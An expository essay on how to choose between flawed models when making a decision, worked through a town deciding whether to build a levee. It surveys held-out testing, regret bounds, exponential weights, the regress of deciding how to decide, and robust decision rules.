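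Jacob and colleagues use data instead. They suggest splitting it in two, using one part to work out what each model recommends and the other to see how well those recommendations would have turned out. The average utility on the held-out part estimates u_M. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) takes a similar approach to comparing how useful statistical models' predictions are for new observations, without assuming that any of the models is true.

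Suppose the town holds back the last 25 years of its record, in which the river flooded twice. Having no levee would have cost an average of 8 units a year and having one would have cost 3, so the test favours models that recommend building. But 25 years is a short test. If the true flood probability is 6%, there is a 21% chance of no floods in that time, and the test would then favour not building. If it is 2%, there is a 40% chance of at least one flood, and one is enough for the test to favour building.

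The test also relies on the town's table for the 3 units a year, because the town has never had a levee and its records don't show what one would have done. The test therefore can't reveal that a levee would trap rainwater behind it.

Held-out data are more useful when they are plentiful and the results don't depend on what anyone does. Jacob and colleagues study models assembled from parts called *modules*, often built by different specialists. For example, one module might describe air pollution and another its effects on health. Bayesians usually update the whole model on all the data at once. This is the best way to learn if the model is correct, but a flaw in one module can distort the conclusions drawn from another.

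One of their simulations has 100 good measurements of a quantity whose true value is 0, and 1,000 more that are too high by 1. The model includes an unknown bias in the second set but assumes it is small, typically about 0.1. The full model therefore attributes much of the bias to the quantity itself, which it estimates to be about 0.5.

Jacob and colleagues scored several ways of predicting the good measurements, using the logarithm of the probability that each gave to them:

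| Basis for the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Good measurements only | −144.5 |
| Prior only | −151.4 |
| Full model, all the data | −165.0 |
| Biased measurements only | −188.8 |

The gap of 20.5 between the first and third rows means the good measurements were about 800 million times as probable when the analyst ignored the other thousand measurements. Even ignoring all the data was better than using the full model. Similarly, in a simplified model relating HPV infection to cervical cancer in 13 countries, the module for infection rates predicted its own data better alone (−64.8) than as part of the full model (−74.9).

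Using more data can worsen expected results when the model is false, as it did for the observer of the fair coin whose predictions got worse after 100 tosses. This is surprising from a Bayesian point of view, because using more data never worsens expected results when the model is correct. Testing the model on held-out data can reveal the problem even when no one knows what is wrong with the model.

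However, which part to discard depends on the task. The second module alone predicted the biased measurements best. Jacob and colleagues also use the logarithmic score as a default, because it can be hard to write a utility function that is both faithful to the question and practical to compute. This default measures fit rather than the results of acting on the model.

### Comparing two models at a time

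There may be too many rival models to test them all. Augenblick, Backus and colleagues (2025), in *Real and Assumed Information*, point out that even when forecasting a quantity from its past values, just listing the possible trends and error terms is daunting. They suppose that people respond by assuming one plausible model and ignoring the rest, which makes them overconfident in their conclusions on average.

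In their example, you have read one of two news sources, only one of which is reliable. The reliable source is right 90% of the time, and the other is right half the time. If you assume that you have read the reliable one, you will be 90% confident in its report. If you think you are equally likely to have read either one, you will be 70% confident. Thinking about a second model can therefore make you less sure, even though you have learned nothing new about the world.

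Laskey (1992), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, describes a way to search a list of models without ever considering more than two at once. An agent has to forecast a series of events. Ideally, she would average over all the models on her list, but she can't compute that. She does the following instead:

1. She makes a forecast with her current model and picks an alternative at random, in a way that gives every model on the list some chance.
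2. After seeing what happens, she multiplies each model's prior by the probability it gave to all the data so far.
3. She keeps whichever of the two has the higher product.

If one model on the list is correct, and she returns to every model infinitely often, her forecasts converge to the correct probabilities. The same procedure works for choosing an adviser. Each day, you compare your present adviser's record with one other person's and switch if the other's is better. Laskey notes that the search can look like the history of science, with long periods of small adjustments and an occasional sudden change when it finds a very different model that fits better.

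The agent has to remember all her data, because each new model must account for the whole past. Laskey therefore considers a forgetful agent, who compares two models only on what happens during a trial period. This agent never settles permanently on a model, because a run of unusual events can make her drop her current one, however good it is.

The risk is large when the events are rare. Suppose model 2 is correct and the town compares it with model 1 over ten years, starting with equal priors. The chance of no floods in that time is 54%, and if there are none, the town would choose model 1. With a trial of fifty years, the chance of choosing model 1 falls to 19%. But longer trials also leave the agent using a bad model for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and gradually lengthening them.

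Forgetting old data can help if conditions change slowly and no model on the list is correct for all periods. An agent who considers only recent data may then find a model that works for now.

Laskey also asks what happens if every model is wrong. The agent who remembers everything then settles on the model with the highest average logarithmic score, which fits best but may not lead to the best decisions. Laskey planned a version of the search for other scores, and the town could in principle compare its models by the losses from acting on them. But the convergence results would still concern the distant future, and Laskey notes that "real forecasters cannot wait until infinity".

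### How much could a better model be worth?

We can also manage without p* by considering everything it might be. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, studies the common practice of estimating a model and then acting as if the estimate were accurate. He argues that we should judge this practice by how it performs in every state we consider possible, including those the model rules out. A decision based on a false model can do well by this standard.

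For example, the town might estimate the flood probability from 50 years of records and build if the estimate is above 3%, that is, if the river flooded at least twice. If the true probability is 6%, there is a 19% chance that this rule leads the town not to build. Not building loses 3 units compared with building, so the expected shortfall is 0.57 units. If the true probability is 2%, there is a 26% chance that the rule leads the town to build. Building then loses 1 unit compared with not building, so the expected shortfall is 0.26 units.

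Economists call this shortfall *regret*. The rule's largest expected regret for any flood probability is about 0.58. Someone who always followed model 1 would have a regret of 7 if the true probability were 10%. The rule therefore looks good, and the town didn't need to assign probabilities to the models. But it had to assume that floods in different years are independent and equally likely. Choosing a rule by its largest regret is also only one of several worst-case criteria, and people might dispute it.

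Eilat and Eliaz (2024), in *Rational Misspecification*, use regret to answer a different question. People often know that their model is crude but don't try to improve it. This may be rational if improving it costs more than it is worth. The trouble is that they would need the better model to know what it is worth. Eilat and Eliaz avoid this by calculating the *most* it could be worth. If a* is the act that someone plans to take on their current model, their regret from ignoring another model g is

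R(g) = max over acts a of E_g[u(a)] − E_g[u(a*)],

where E_g is the expected value according to g. The most that a better model could be worth is the largest value of R(g) among the models that are consistent with what the person already knows. If data would cost more than this, they shouldn't buy it, and Eilat and Eliaz call them *rationally misspecified*.

Suppose the town plans not to build and is certain only that the flood probability is at most 8%. The worst case for its plan is 8%, where not building is worth −8 and building is worth −3. A survey of the river can't be worth more than the difference, 5 units, so the town can tell without a prior that it should refuse to pay 6 for one. But if the town knew nothing about the flood probability, the bound would be 97 units, which would rule out hardly any surveys.

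The bound can also be too low. In an example from Eilat and Eliaz, a buyer bids for an item from a seller who knows its quality. The figures below are one case of it:

- The item is worth between $0 and $1,000 to the seller, with every value equally likely, and 20% more to the buyer. The seller accepts any bid that is at least the item's value to the seller.
- The buyer knows how often each quality and each asking price occurs but thinks the two are unrelated. An average item is worth $600 to the buyer, who therefore bids $300.
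- In fact, the seller accepts $300 only for items worth less than that, which are worth $180 to the buyer on average. The buyer loses an expected $36.

Someone now offers to sell the buyer separate records of asking prices for items in the lower and upper halves of the quality range. Eilat and Eliaz's bound on the value of these records is $22.50. With the records, the buyer would lower the bid to $150 and lose an expected $9, so the records are actually worth $27. A buyer who turned them down at $25 would be rationally misspecified and $2 worse off than one who bought them.

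This doesn't contradict Eilat and Eliaz, who describe the quantity as a bound on the buyer's *subjective* assessment. In every model the buyer considers, price and quality are unrelated within each half of the range. The bound is the most a better model could be worth if one of those models is true, but they all share the buyer's mistake.

### Following the best track record

If a decision recurs, the town can learn from results without assuming that any of its models is true. Suppose that each morning it decides whether to put up a temporary barrier, which costs 3 units, and that a flood without the barrier costs 100. The town has ten models, each of which recommends the barrier on some days but not others. Dividing the costs by 100 puts each day's loss between 0 and 1.

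In the *exponential-weights* algorithm, the weight on model i is proportional to

e^(−ηLᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the total loss so far from following model i, and η is a positive number that determines how quickly the town reacts. With η at 0.136, a model that recommends no barrier on the day of a flood has its weight multiplied by 0.87. A model that recommends the barrier has its weight multiplied by 0.996. (The town then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.)

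For some decisions, such as how much water to release from a dam, one can follow the weighted average of the models' recommendations. But the town must either put up the barrier or leave it down, so it can instead follow one model picked at random each morning, using the weights as probabilities. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) states a version of the guarantee that covers this case.

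Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that after T rounds with N models, the total loss exceeds that of the best model by at most

ln N / η + Tη / 8.

The proof tracks W, the sum of the unscaled weights, which starts at N. If the town's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds with a total expected loss of L, W is at most N e^(−ηL + Tη²/8). But W is also at least the weight of the best model, which is e^(−ηL_best). Combining these two limits on W and taking logarithms gives the bound.

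The best choice of η is √(8 ln N / T), which makes the *average* loss exceed the best model's by at most

√(ln N / (2T)).

With 10 models and 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.034. With 20 models it is 0.039, so adding more models to the list increases it only slightly.

The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of events. It doesn't require the floods to be independent or to follow any probability distribution, so the weights, which summarize past losses, need not be probabilities that a model is true. Bayes' rule is a special case of the same formula. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) describes a version that starts with unequal weights. If those weights are the priors, η is 1, and a model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened, the new weights are exactly the posterior probabilities. The guarantee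 above doesn't carry over directly to this case, because that loss has no upper limit.

The guarantee is weak for rare disasters such as floods, though. On the town's original scale, 0.034 is 3.4 units a day, which is more than the 3 units a day it would take to put up the barrier every day. The town would need about 128,000 days, or 350 years, to bring the guaranteed excess down to 0.3 units a day. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the algorithm often does better.

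The town also has to decide which models to include, how to measure losses and how long to plan for. If it tried to judge those choices by their results too, it would again have to decide which model to use, this time to evaluate the choices themselves.

### Hypotheses that make promises

Exponential weights require the loss from every model's recommendation, including the ones the town didn't follow. Those losses are easy to calculate if the barrier doesn't affect the river, but often nobody knows what would have happened if the town had followed a different recommendation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a way to learn from only the rewards one receives.

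They start from a different weakness of expected utility theory. Suppose you can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, you should work out the digit, since it follows from mathematics and a perfectly rational person would know it. But nobody can do this in practice, and taking the 0.6 seems reasonable.

In their theory, an agent faces a series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* recommends an option each time and promises a reward. The agent makes its own choice and its own estimate of the reward. It tests a hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and the *record* of the hypothesis is the sum, over those tests, of

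reward received − reward promised.

To be rational in Oesterheld and colleagues' sense, an agent must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

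Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new, remote digit of π and a known amount x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises x. Acting on it always yields what it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises slightly less than one half. If the agent can't predict the digits, acting on this hypothesis yields one half on average, so its record improves and the agent's estimates must eventually be about one half or more. Since the agent mustn't overestimate, it must actually earn the larger of x and one half on average. It can do so only by nearly always taking the digit when x is below one half and taking x when x is above one half.

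Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent can meet both conditions by holding auctions. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose a hypothesis starts with 1.5 units and always promises 0.9 but delivers 0.6. It loses 0.3 each time it wins, so after three wins it has only 0.6 left to bid, and a hypothesis that promises and delivers 0.7 takes over. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that one with a bad record gets another chance from time to time.

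Oesterheld and colleagues argue that their criterion is better than requiring low regret in the sense studied by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. Suppose one option always pays one half. The other pays 1 if someone who has read your program predicts that you will take the first option, and nothing otherwise. If you always take the first option, you earn one half each time, but your regret is also one half because the other option would have paid 1. You can't avoid regret here if you can't randomize. In Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, the agent learns to take the first option, because a hypothesis that recommends it and predicts a payoff of one half is always correct.

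The theory requires a set of hypotheses and unlimited time to test them, but it doesn't require a prior over the hypotheses or an assumption that any of them describes the world correctly. It also counts only the reward from the present decision, so an agent may do well each day while its choices make later decisions worse.

### When a good record is not enough

All these methods compare a person's results with those of the models on a list, so the comparison is easy to pass when the models are bad. If each of the town's ten models loses at least 0.5 a day, exponential weights guarantee only that the town won't lose much more than the best of them. But a town that loses 50 units a day when a barrier costs 3 can tell from those losses that it needs another model, even if one of its ten has nearly all the weight.

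Changing conditions are harder to notice. Suppose one model is right every day for the first 500 days and wrong every day for the next 500, while another is wrong for the first 500 and right for the rest. Each has an average loss of 0.5, so the guarantee of 0.034 above the best single model allows an average loss of 0.534, although someone who switched at the right time would have lost nothing. A learner that gives old results less weight would adapt sooner, but would also be more likely to abandon a good model after bad luck. The town needs some idea of how often conditions change to decide how much less weight to give old results.

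The town decides only once whether to build the levee, so any record of results will come too late to inform the decision. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their agent eventually learns to bet well on the digits of π but may bet badly at first, and they deny that any theory could tell people in practice what odds to accept on a single unproved mathematical claim.

The town might instead look at the record of the method behind each model. If the engineers who produced model 2 have used the same method on sixty other rivers, and towns that followed their advice did well, that is a reason to follow it here. It is a better reason than the town's own 50 years of data could provide, but only if the sixty rivers resemble the town's river. If they are all mountain streams and the town lies on a flat delta, the record may not help much.

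## The regress of deciding how to decide

Before the levee town trusts a method with a good record on sixty other rivers, it should find out whether those rivers are like its own. An engineer could spend a week or a year on this, and the town has to decide how much of the engineer's time to pay for. To decide that, the town needs another model, of what engineers discover and how quickly, and it may have no more reason to trust that model than it has to trust the two models of the river.

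### A bet on a digit of π

Savage raised a version of this problem in 1967, and *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) takes his passage as a starting point. In his example, someone has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Suppose you win $10 if you correctly say whether the digit is odd or even, and working it out would cost $50 in computer time. Guessing gains you $5 on average and working it out loses you $40, so you should guess.

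Expected utility theory doesn't permit this reasoning. It requires you to work out whatever follows from what you know, even if doing so costs five times the prize, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a remote binary digit. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

The natural way to allow for this is to treat the digit as uncertain and thinking as an act that takes time and effort. But deciding whether to think also takes thought. You may not know whether the program will run for an hour or a month. You could estimate this first, but then you would have to decide how much effort to put into the estimate.

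### The argument in steps

The same reasoning applies to models:

1. Choosing a model is a decision.
2. A rational decision requires a rationally chosen model.
3. The model used to choose a model is always a new one.
4. If every choice has to wait for another, nobody ever gets to make one.
5. Therefore, nobody ever makes a rational decision.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is very hard to believe. Anyone who still holds that rational decisions need models has to reject or weaken at least one premise.

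Premise 1 is doubtful as a description of what people do. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella thinks of rain and no rain without first selecting those two states from a list of alternatives. Smith's *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) has the subtitle "Is There a Regress Problem?", and a person who rejects premise 1 can answer that there usually isn't. But a model can be bad even if nobody chose it. The reply is also of little use to the town, which has to choose because two engineers have given it models that lead to different acts.

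### Lipman's construction

Economists often explain imperfect choices by the time and effort that better ones would take. A shopper who buys the second-best vinegar may have sensibly decided not to spend half an hour comparing bottles. Critics find this explanation inconsistent because it assumes that people choose their method of choosing perfectly, even though that choice takes effort too. Lipman set out to show that the assumption is consistent.

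In one of Lipman's examples, you choose between $100 and a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. You can see the number, so you have all the information you need, but you haven't worked out what it implies. Lipman represents this by giving you two possible states, "prime" and "not prime", although one of them is logically impossible, and he models thinking as finding out which states to eliminate.

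He then enlarges the problem step by step. The probabilities and costs below are hypothetical:

1. Start with the acts. You think the number is equally likely to be prime or not, so each act is worth $100.
2. Add every procedure that could reduce your uncertainty. A procedure starts with an act or a computation, and each possible result of a computation leads to another act or computation. One procedure is to run a program that tests the number, then choose. This brings in $200 half the time and $100 half the time, or $150 on average before costs.
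3. Add your uncertainty about those procedures. You think the program will take up either $20 or $90 worth of your time, with equal chance. Running it is therefore worth $95, and you would rather take the $100.
4. Add every procedure that could reduce *this* uncertainty. For $5, a friend will tell you how long the program takes. If the cost is $20, you run it and end up with $130 on average. If the cost is $90, you take the $100. Asking your friend is worth $115 less the $5 fee, or $110, which makes it the best option so far.
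5. Add your uncertainty about the friend, and so on.

The best option keeps changing, so your choice depends on where the series stops. Lipman requires only that adding options doesn't change what you think of the options you already had.

Write A for the original acts and F(D) for the set of options we get from D after adding the uncertainty about everything in D and then every procedure that could reduce it. The series is A, F(A), F(F(A)) and so on. Lipman looks for a *fixed point*, which is a set of options D with

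D = F(D).

At a fixed point, the options already include every way of finding out more, and the states represent all the uncertainty about those options.

Even repeating the step infinitely often isn't enough. Suppose we collect every option that appears after some finite number of steps. A procedure that investigates first the number, then the program, then the friend, and so on through every level isn't in the collection, because each option there involves only finitely many levels. But the procedure becomes possible once all the levels are in place, so it is a new option and brings new uncertainty.

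The ordinal numbers continue past the finite ones. The ordinal ω comes after every finite number, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then by ω + ω and far beyond. Lipman extends the series along the ordinals and proves that it eventually reaches a fixed point.

The proof works because one procedure can use only a limited number of levels. A computation has a limited number of possible results, which limits how many branches a procedure can have, and Lipman assumes that each computation uses a limited number of levels. For any such limit, there is an ordinal so large that no series of lower levels within the limit can reach it. When the construction gets to that ordinal, every procedure has already appeared at an earlier step.

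Computations must be restricted in some way. If you could always compute whether the true state belonged to any given set of states, there would be more procedures than states, so the states could never represent all your uncertainty about the procedures. With stronger restrictions, the ordinary infinite series is enough. It is enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and if there is a maximum number of steps. Lipman thinks a maximum is reasonable for someone with a deadline but otherwise artificial, because there is usually time for one more computation.

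You don't have to work through the series yourself. The modeller, an economist who wants to predict your choice, does that. Once the economist has a model that includes all your options and everything you think about them, you just take the option that seems best to you. Lipman concludes that economists can assume people choose the procedure that seems best to them, and still hold that they choose imperfectly.

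This amounts to rejecting premise 3. At the fixed point, a single model includes every way the person can improve their view of the problem, so choosing among those ways doesn't require a new model.

### Perceptions can be wrong at the fixed point

Lipman's theorem takes people's perceptions as given, and Lipman allows that these may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". About one in 1,150 numbers with 500 digits is prime, so if someone picked the number at random, the uncertain payoff is worth nearly $200. But if you believe that very long numbers are almost always prime and that programs for testing them are frauds, you will take the $100, and the theorem applies to you as well as to a mathematician. Lipman cites the philosopher Karl Popper's remark that we try to understand even lunatics' behaviour in this way, by supposing that they do what seems best to them.

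The theorem also applies to a town that has never thought of groundwater. The town's states describe the river, its procedures are ways of learning about the river, and its doubts about those procedures concern gauges and engineers. The modeller can continue this series through the ordinals to a fixed point without anyone checking the cellars for groundwater. At the fixed point, the town has every procedure for reducing the uncertainty it perceives, but that uncertainty doesn't include groundwater.

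Lipman acknowledges that his proof shows a fixed point exists but not how to construct one. He writes that a complete theory would explain how the objective facts of a problem lead to a person's perception of it, and how that perception leads to a choice. His own theory covers only the second step, and he calls the formation of priors an important and difficult problem.

He illustrates the difficulty with a person choosing among 45,000 strategies. If the second strategy on the list is always better than the first, the person will probably notice and avoid the first, but may well miss the better strategy if it is in row 20,000. The two lists describe the same problem, yet the person perceives them differently and may choose differently.

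The question of which model to use concerns how people get from the facts to their perception of the problem. Lipman shows that we can consistently assume people choose their procedures optimally, given how they see the problem. A town can therefore satisfy his theory and still flood because it relied on a bad model.

### Answers that stay the same at every level

The economists Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser published a treatment of the regress in 1988. Lipman came across it after finishing his paper and says its approach and conclusions are quite different from his. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, nonetheless groups Lipman with Mongin and Walliser, as writers who equate the problem a person really faces with the limit of the series.

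Thorstad distinguishes this from a second strategy, which is to prove that rational deliberation always leads to the same act from some level upwards. If every level above the third leads the town to build, the town should build, even though the series never ends. This reply rejects premise 4.

It is hard to show that the levels agree. According to Thorstad, Mongin found in 2000 that a solution exists only if the person's deliberation is a constant function, which returns the same act in every state of the world. The town's deliberation would then have to end in the same decision whether the engineers found heavy silt in the riverbed or none. Thorstad notes that it is usually irrational to deliberate in a way that ignores the evidence.

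Thorstad also objects to an assumption behind both strategies, that an act is rational if it results from rational deliberation. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. They rely on a quick method that usually works, and overriding such methods every time would take too much effort. So relying on it may have been rational, but the answer is still a mistake, and they withdraw it when someone points this out.

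Thorstad proposes keeping the levels separate. An act is rational if no other act has higher expected utility, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has higher expected utility, counting the time and effort each takes. People face decision problems only at the first few levels, because deliberating at higher levels is either impossible for them or not worth the effort. Premise 2 is then false, since an act can be rational even if the person never decided how to choose it.

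This seems right but incomplete. If building is the best act, choosing it by a bad procedure doesn't make it worse. But expected utility is relative to a model at every level. Separating the levels stops the town's doubts from spreading to higher levels, but it doesn't settle which of the two models the town should use.

### When it is rational to stop

In practice, people do stop deliberating about how to decide. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, treats the regress as the problem of explaining what makes stopping rational. On Lin's account, a person can justifiably stop once more deliberation about how to decide is no longer *obviously* better than taking one of the available acts. This rejects premise 2, because the person then acts on a view of the problem that they haven't chosen by further reasoning.

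The town can sometimes show that it has reached this point. Eilat and Eliaz's bound, for example, lets it turn down an overpriced survey of the river without first deciding how to value surveys. But the word "obviously" makes the condition easy to meet. A town that has never heard of groundwater sees no obvious benefit in more deliberation, so it may stop early, even though its ignorance is the reason it ought to continue.

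The philosopher Jon Elster recommended stopping the regress at some level by *satisficing*, which means accepting an option that is good enough without looking for the best one. Thorstad replies that satisficing requires further decisions. You have to set a standard for "good enough", choose the order in which to look at the options, and decide when to lower the standard. People often deliberate about all of these, and then the regress continues.

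Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, starts by observing that every decision is forced. At each moment you either act or keep deliberating, and to keep deliberating is also a choice with consequences. Harris's principle is "when forced, do your best". A town that waits for a justified way to choose its model has no levee for each year it waits, so waiting doesn't exempt it from deciding under uncertainty.

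Harris also shows that a regress is easy to end if you don't care how it ends. Suppose your rule is to choose the worst option whenever you are uncertain, and you apply it to your choice of rules as well. The rule then selects itself at every level, so you can act at once, but you will act terribly. The town could do something similar by always using the oldest model in the archive, including when it decides how to choose models. It would never face a regress, but that would be no evidence that the oldest model was any good.

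### Doubts about the decision rule

Much of the recent work is about people who are unsure which rule to follow, rather than which model to use. Suppose the town accepts model 1 but has doubts about expected utility. Some councillors prefer a cautious rule, which values an act halfway between its expected utility and its worst result. Building is worth −3 by either rule. Not building has an expected utility of −2 and a worst result of −100, so its value by the cautious rule is −51. The town should therefore build according to the cautious rule, but not according to expected utility. If it trusts both rules to some degree, it seems to need a further rule to resolve the conflict, and it may be unsure about that rule too.

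Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, uses this to argue that at least one rule must apply to people whether or not they accept it. If every rule applied only to people who accept it, someone with doubts about the rules at every level could never act rationally, because each doubt would have to be resolved at a higher level. Even an ideal reasoner, who makes no logical mistakes and calculates without effort, should have some doubt at every level, because theories about what we ought to do are hard to prove. Ideal reasoners could then never act rationally, but surely they sometimes can.

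The economist Philip Trammell avoids this conclusion by proving that, under certain conditions, the series of rules settles on a definite value for each act. As Tarsney summarizes them, the conditions are that the person takes only finitely many rules seriously at each level, that the rules give every act a value on a shared numerical scale, and that the rules are *compromising*. A compromising rule gives an act a value strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below, unless these are equal.

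Both of the town's rules meet these conditions. Suppose it trusts them equally and applies them again to their own disagreement. The average of −2 and −51 is −26.5. The cautious rule takes the value halfway between that average and −51, which is −38.75. Both figures are now below −3, so both rules favour building, and further levels narrow the range towards −34.7. If the town's trust in the cautious rule is t at every level, not building ends up with a value of

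−2 − 98t / (1 + t).

This is below −3 whenever t is more than 1/97, so the town should build if it has more than about 1% trust in the cautious rule.

The town would get a stranger answer if it took seriously a less compromising rule, such as one that values each act at its worst result. Suppose it has 1% trust in that rule and 99% in expected utility. Under the worst-result rule, not building is worth −100 at every level. Under expected utility, it is worth −2, then −2.98, then −3.95, and the figure keeps falling towards −100. If the town went on for long enough, it would pay nearly 100 units for a levee because of its 1% trust in the worst-result rule. Trammell's conditions exclude such a rule, but Tarsney points out that they also exclude some popular ones, including following whichever moral theory you find most probable. Tarsney adds that an ideal reasoner should probably take infinitely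 many rules seriously, which can also prevent the series from settling.

Tarsney's own solution is to stop the regress at one rule, a version of the *enkratic principle*, which requires people to act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. In Tarsney's version, a person should choose the act with the highest expected *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the objective reasons for it. The rule applies even to people who reject it. If the utilities in the levee table measure the strength of those reasons, then under model 1 the town should not build, however much it trusts the cautious rule. Trammell's method leads an evenly divided town to build, so the two solutions can lead to opposite decisions.

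Tarsney (2019), in a draft of *Metanormative Regress*, argues that every theory of rationality has rules that apply even to people who doubt them, though this may seem harsh. Whatever the right theory is, it will include some requirement, and some people could be uncertain of that requirement. Anyone who thinks the requirement still applies to those people has already accepted a rule of this kind.

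The draft also describes how the regress might return. To average over two moral theories, one counting total welfare and the other average welfare, you need to know how much total welfare is worth a given amount of average welfare. People can be unsure about this exchange rate, and then about how to handle that uncertainty. To address this, the later version treats moral theories as rival ways of placing acts on a common scale, so that a different exchange rate counts as a different theory.

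### From rules to models

Trammell's result has a close counterpart for models. Suppose some councillors think model 2 deserves a weight of 10% and others think it deserves 50%. Not building is then worth −2.4 on the first view and −4 on the second. If the council gives some weight to each view, the result lies between those figures. If the council is also unsure how to weight the views, the range of possible values is narrower still, and under suitable conditions the values converge as this process repeats.

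But the final value can't lie outside the range that the models set at the start. This restriction makes sense for rules. If every rule you take seriously gives an act a value between −51 and −2, it would be odd to value it at −80 because you were unsure which rule was right. With models, however, the right value may well lie outside the range. Both of the town's models give building a value of −3, so every level of the series does too, even though the right value may be −7 if the town has forgotten cloudbursts.

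Tarsney's solution is even harder to transfer, because it would require a model that the town ought to use whether or not the town believes it. A rule of rationality might apply regardless of what the town believes, but it is difficult to see how a flood probability of 2% could. Tarsney doesn't try to supply such a model. In his framework, each choice starts with a person's options and their probabilities, which the enkratic principle takes as inputs.

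The 2019 draft helps to explain the difference by comparing it to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. In the dialogue, a tortoise accepts a statement A and also that if A is true, so is B. But it refuses to accept B until Achilles adds a premise saying that if both of those statements are true, then B is true. It then asks for a premise to cover the new premise, and so on forever. Many philosophers conclude that a rule of inference isn't just another premise. Tarsney suggests that the enkratic principle is likewise a rule for reasoning about what to do, so a person can follow it without first establishing it as a premise.

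A flood model, such as "the river floods in 2% of years", is a premise about the river. If it is false, the town can reason from it without a mistake and still be flooded. The town may be entitled to stop looking for further arguments at some point, as Lin and Harris maintain. But that entitlement comes from the resources that continuing would take, which have no bearing on how often the river floods.

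## Decision rules for people who doubt all their models

Once the levee town stops looking for better models, it has to act on the ones it has, even if it doesn't fully trust any of them. Several economists and statisticians have proposed rules for this situation that are more cautious than expected utility. These rules penalize acts that would turn out badly if the models are wrong.

### Ellsberg's urns

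A puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg partly motivates these rules. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2015) describes a version with two urns of 100 balls each, where every ball is red or blue. Urn A has 50 of each colour, but you know nothing about the mix in urn B. You win $100 if you draw a red ball from the urn of your choice. Many people choose urn A, and they choose it again if the prize is for a blue ball.

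No probabilities for urn B fit both choices, because together the choices imply that the chances of red and blue in B add up to less than 100%.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that permits both choices. You keep a set of probability models, score each act by its lowest expected utility across the set, and choose the act with the highest score. Suppose you think urn B has between 40 and 60 red balls, and you value money in proportion to its amount. A bet on red in B then scores $40, because there may be only 40 red balls, and a bet on blue also scores $40, because there may be 60. Either bet on urn A scores $50.

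Under this rule, not building the levee scores −6, because it is worth −2 on model 1 and −6 on model 2. Building scores −3, so the town should build, and it doesn't need to weigh the two models against each other.

However, the result depends heavily on which models are in the set. If an engineer adds a far-fetched model with a flood probability of 50%, the score for not building falls to −50, and the town should be willing to pay almost that much for a levee. If the town keeps only model 1, the rule is the same as expected utility and the town should not build. The rule only protects against uncertainty about which model in the set is right, so it can fail when all of them are wrong. If the true probability is 15%, for example, the score of −6 is far too optimistic.

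If the town put every possible distribution into the set, its rule would become minimax, an older rule that the statistician Abraham Wald studied. Not building would then score −100, whatever the evidence about the river. Watson and Holmes object that minimax treats every situation "with extreme pessimism".

### Guarding against models that nobody has proposed

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues look for something between these extremes. They start with a set Q of *structured models*, each proposed for a reason, such as a scientific theory. Every other probability distribution is an *unstructured model*, which nobody needs to find believable. As Cerreia-Vioglio puts it in Orlando's *When Models Are Wrong*, the unstructured models "act as a safety belt", because they help show how sensitive a decision is to errors in the structured ones.

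The value of an act f is

V(f) = min over p { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) },

where p can be any distribution and c(p, q) measures how far p lies from the structured model q. It may help to imagine an opponent who chooses p to make the act look as bad as possible. The opponent has to pay a penalty, which is zero for a structured model and positive for anything else. A disastrous but far-fetched distribution therefore has little influence.

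In the most convenient version, the penalty is relative entropy multiplied by a positive number L. The formula then simplifies to

V(f) = min over q in Q of −L ln E_q[e^(−u(f)/L)],

which a person can calculate from the structured models alone. A high L means that the person trusts these models, and a low L means that they fear the models are wrong. With a single structured model, this is a rule that the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent had adapted from *robust control*, a branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system stable when disturbances don't behave as the model predicts.

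Suppose the town has only model 1. Building is worth −3 whether or not there is a flood, so the opponent can't make it look any worse. Not building is worth

−L ln(0.98 + 0.02 e^(100/L)).

| L | Flood probability the opponent chooses | Value of not building |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.1% | −6.01 |
| 100 | 5.3% | −3.38 |
| 200 | 3.3% | −2.58 |
| No limit | 2% | −2 |

When L is 100, for example, the opponent raises the flood probability to 5.3%, which lowers the expected utility of not building to −5.26. Adding back the penalty of 1.88 for moving that far from 2% gives a value of −3.38, so the town should build. The best choice changes when L is about 128, and when L is 200 the town should not build.

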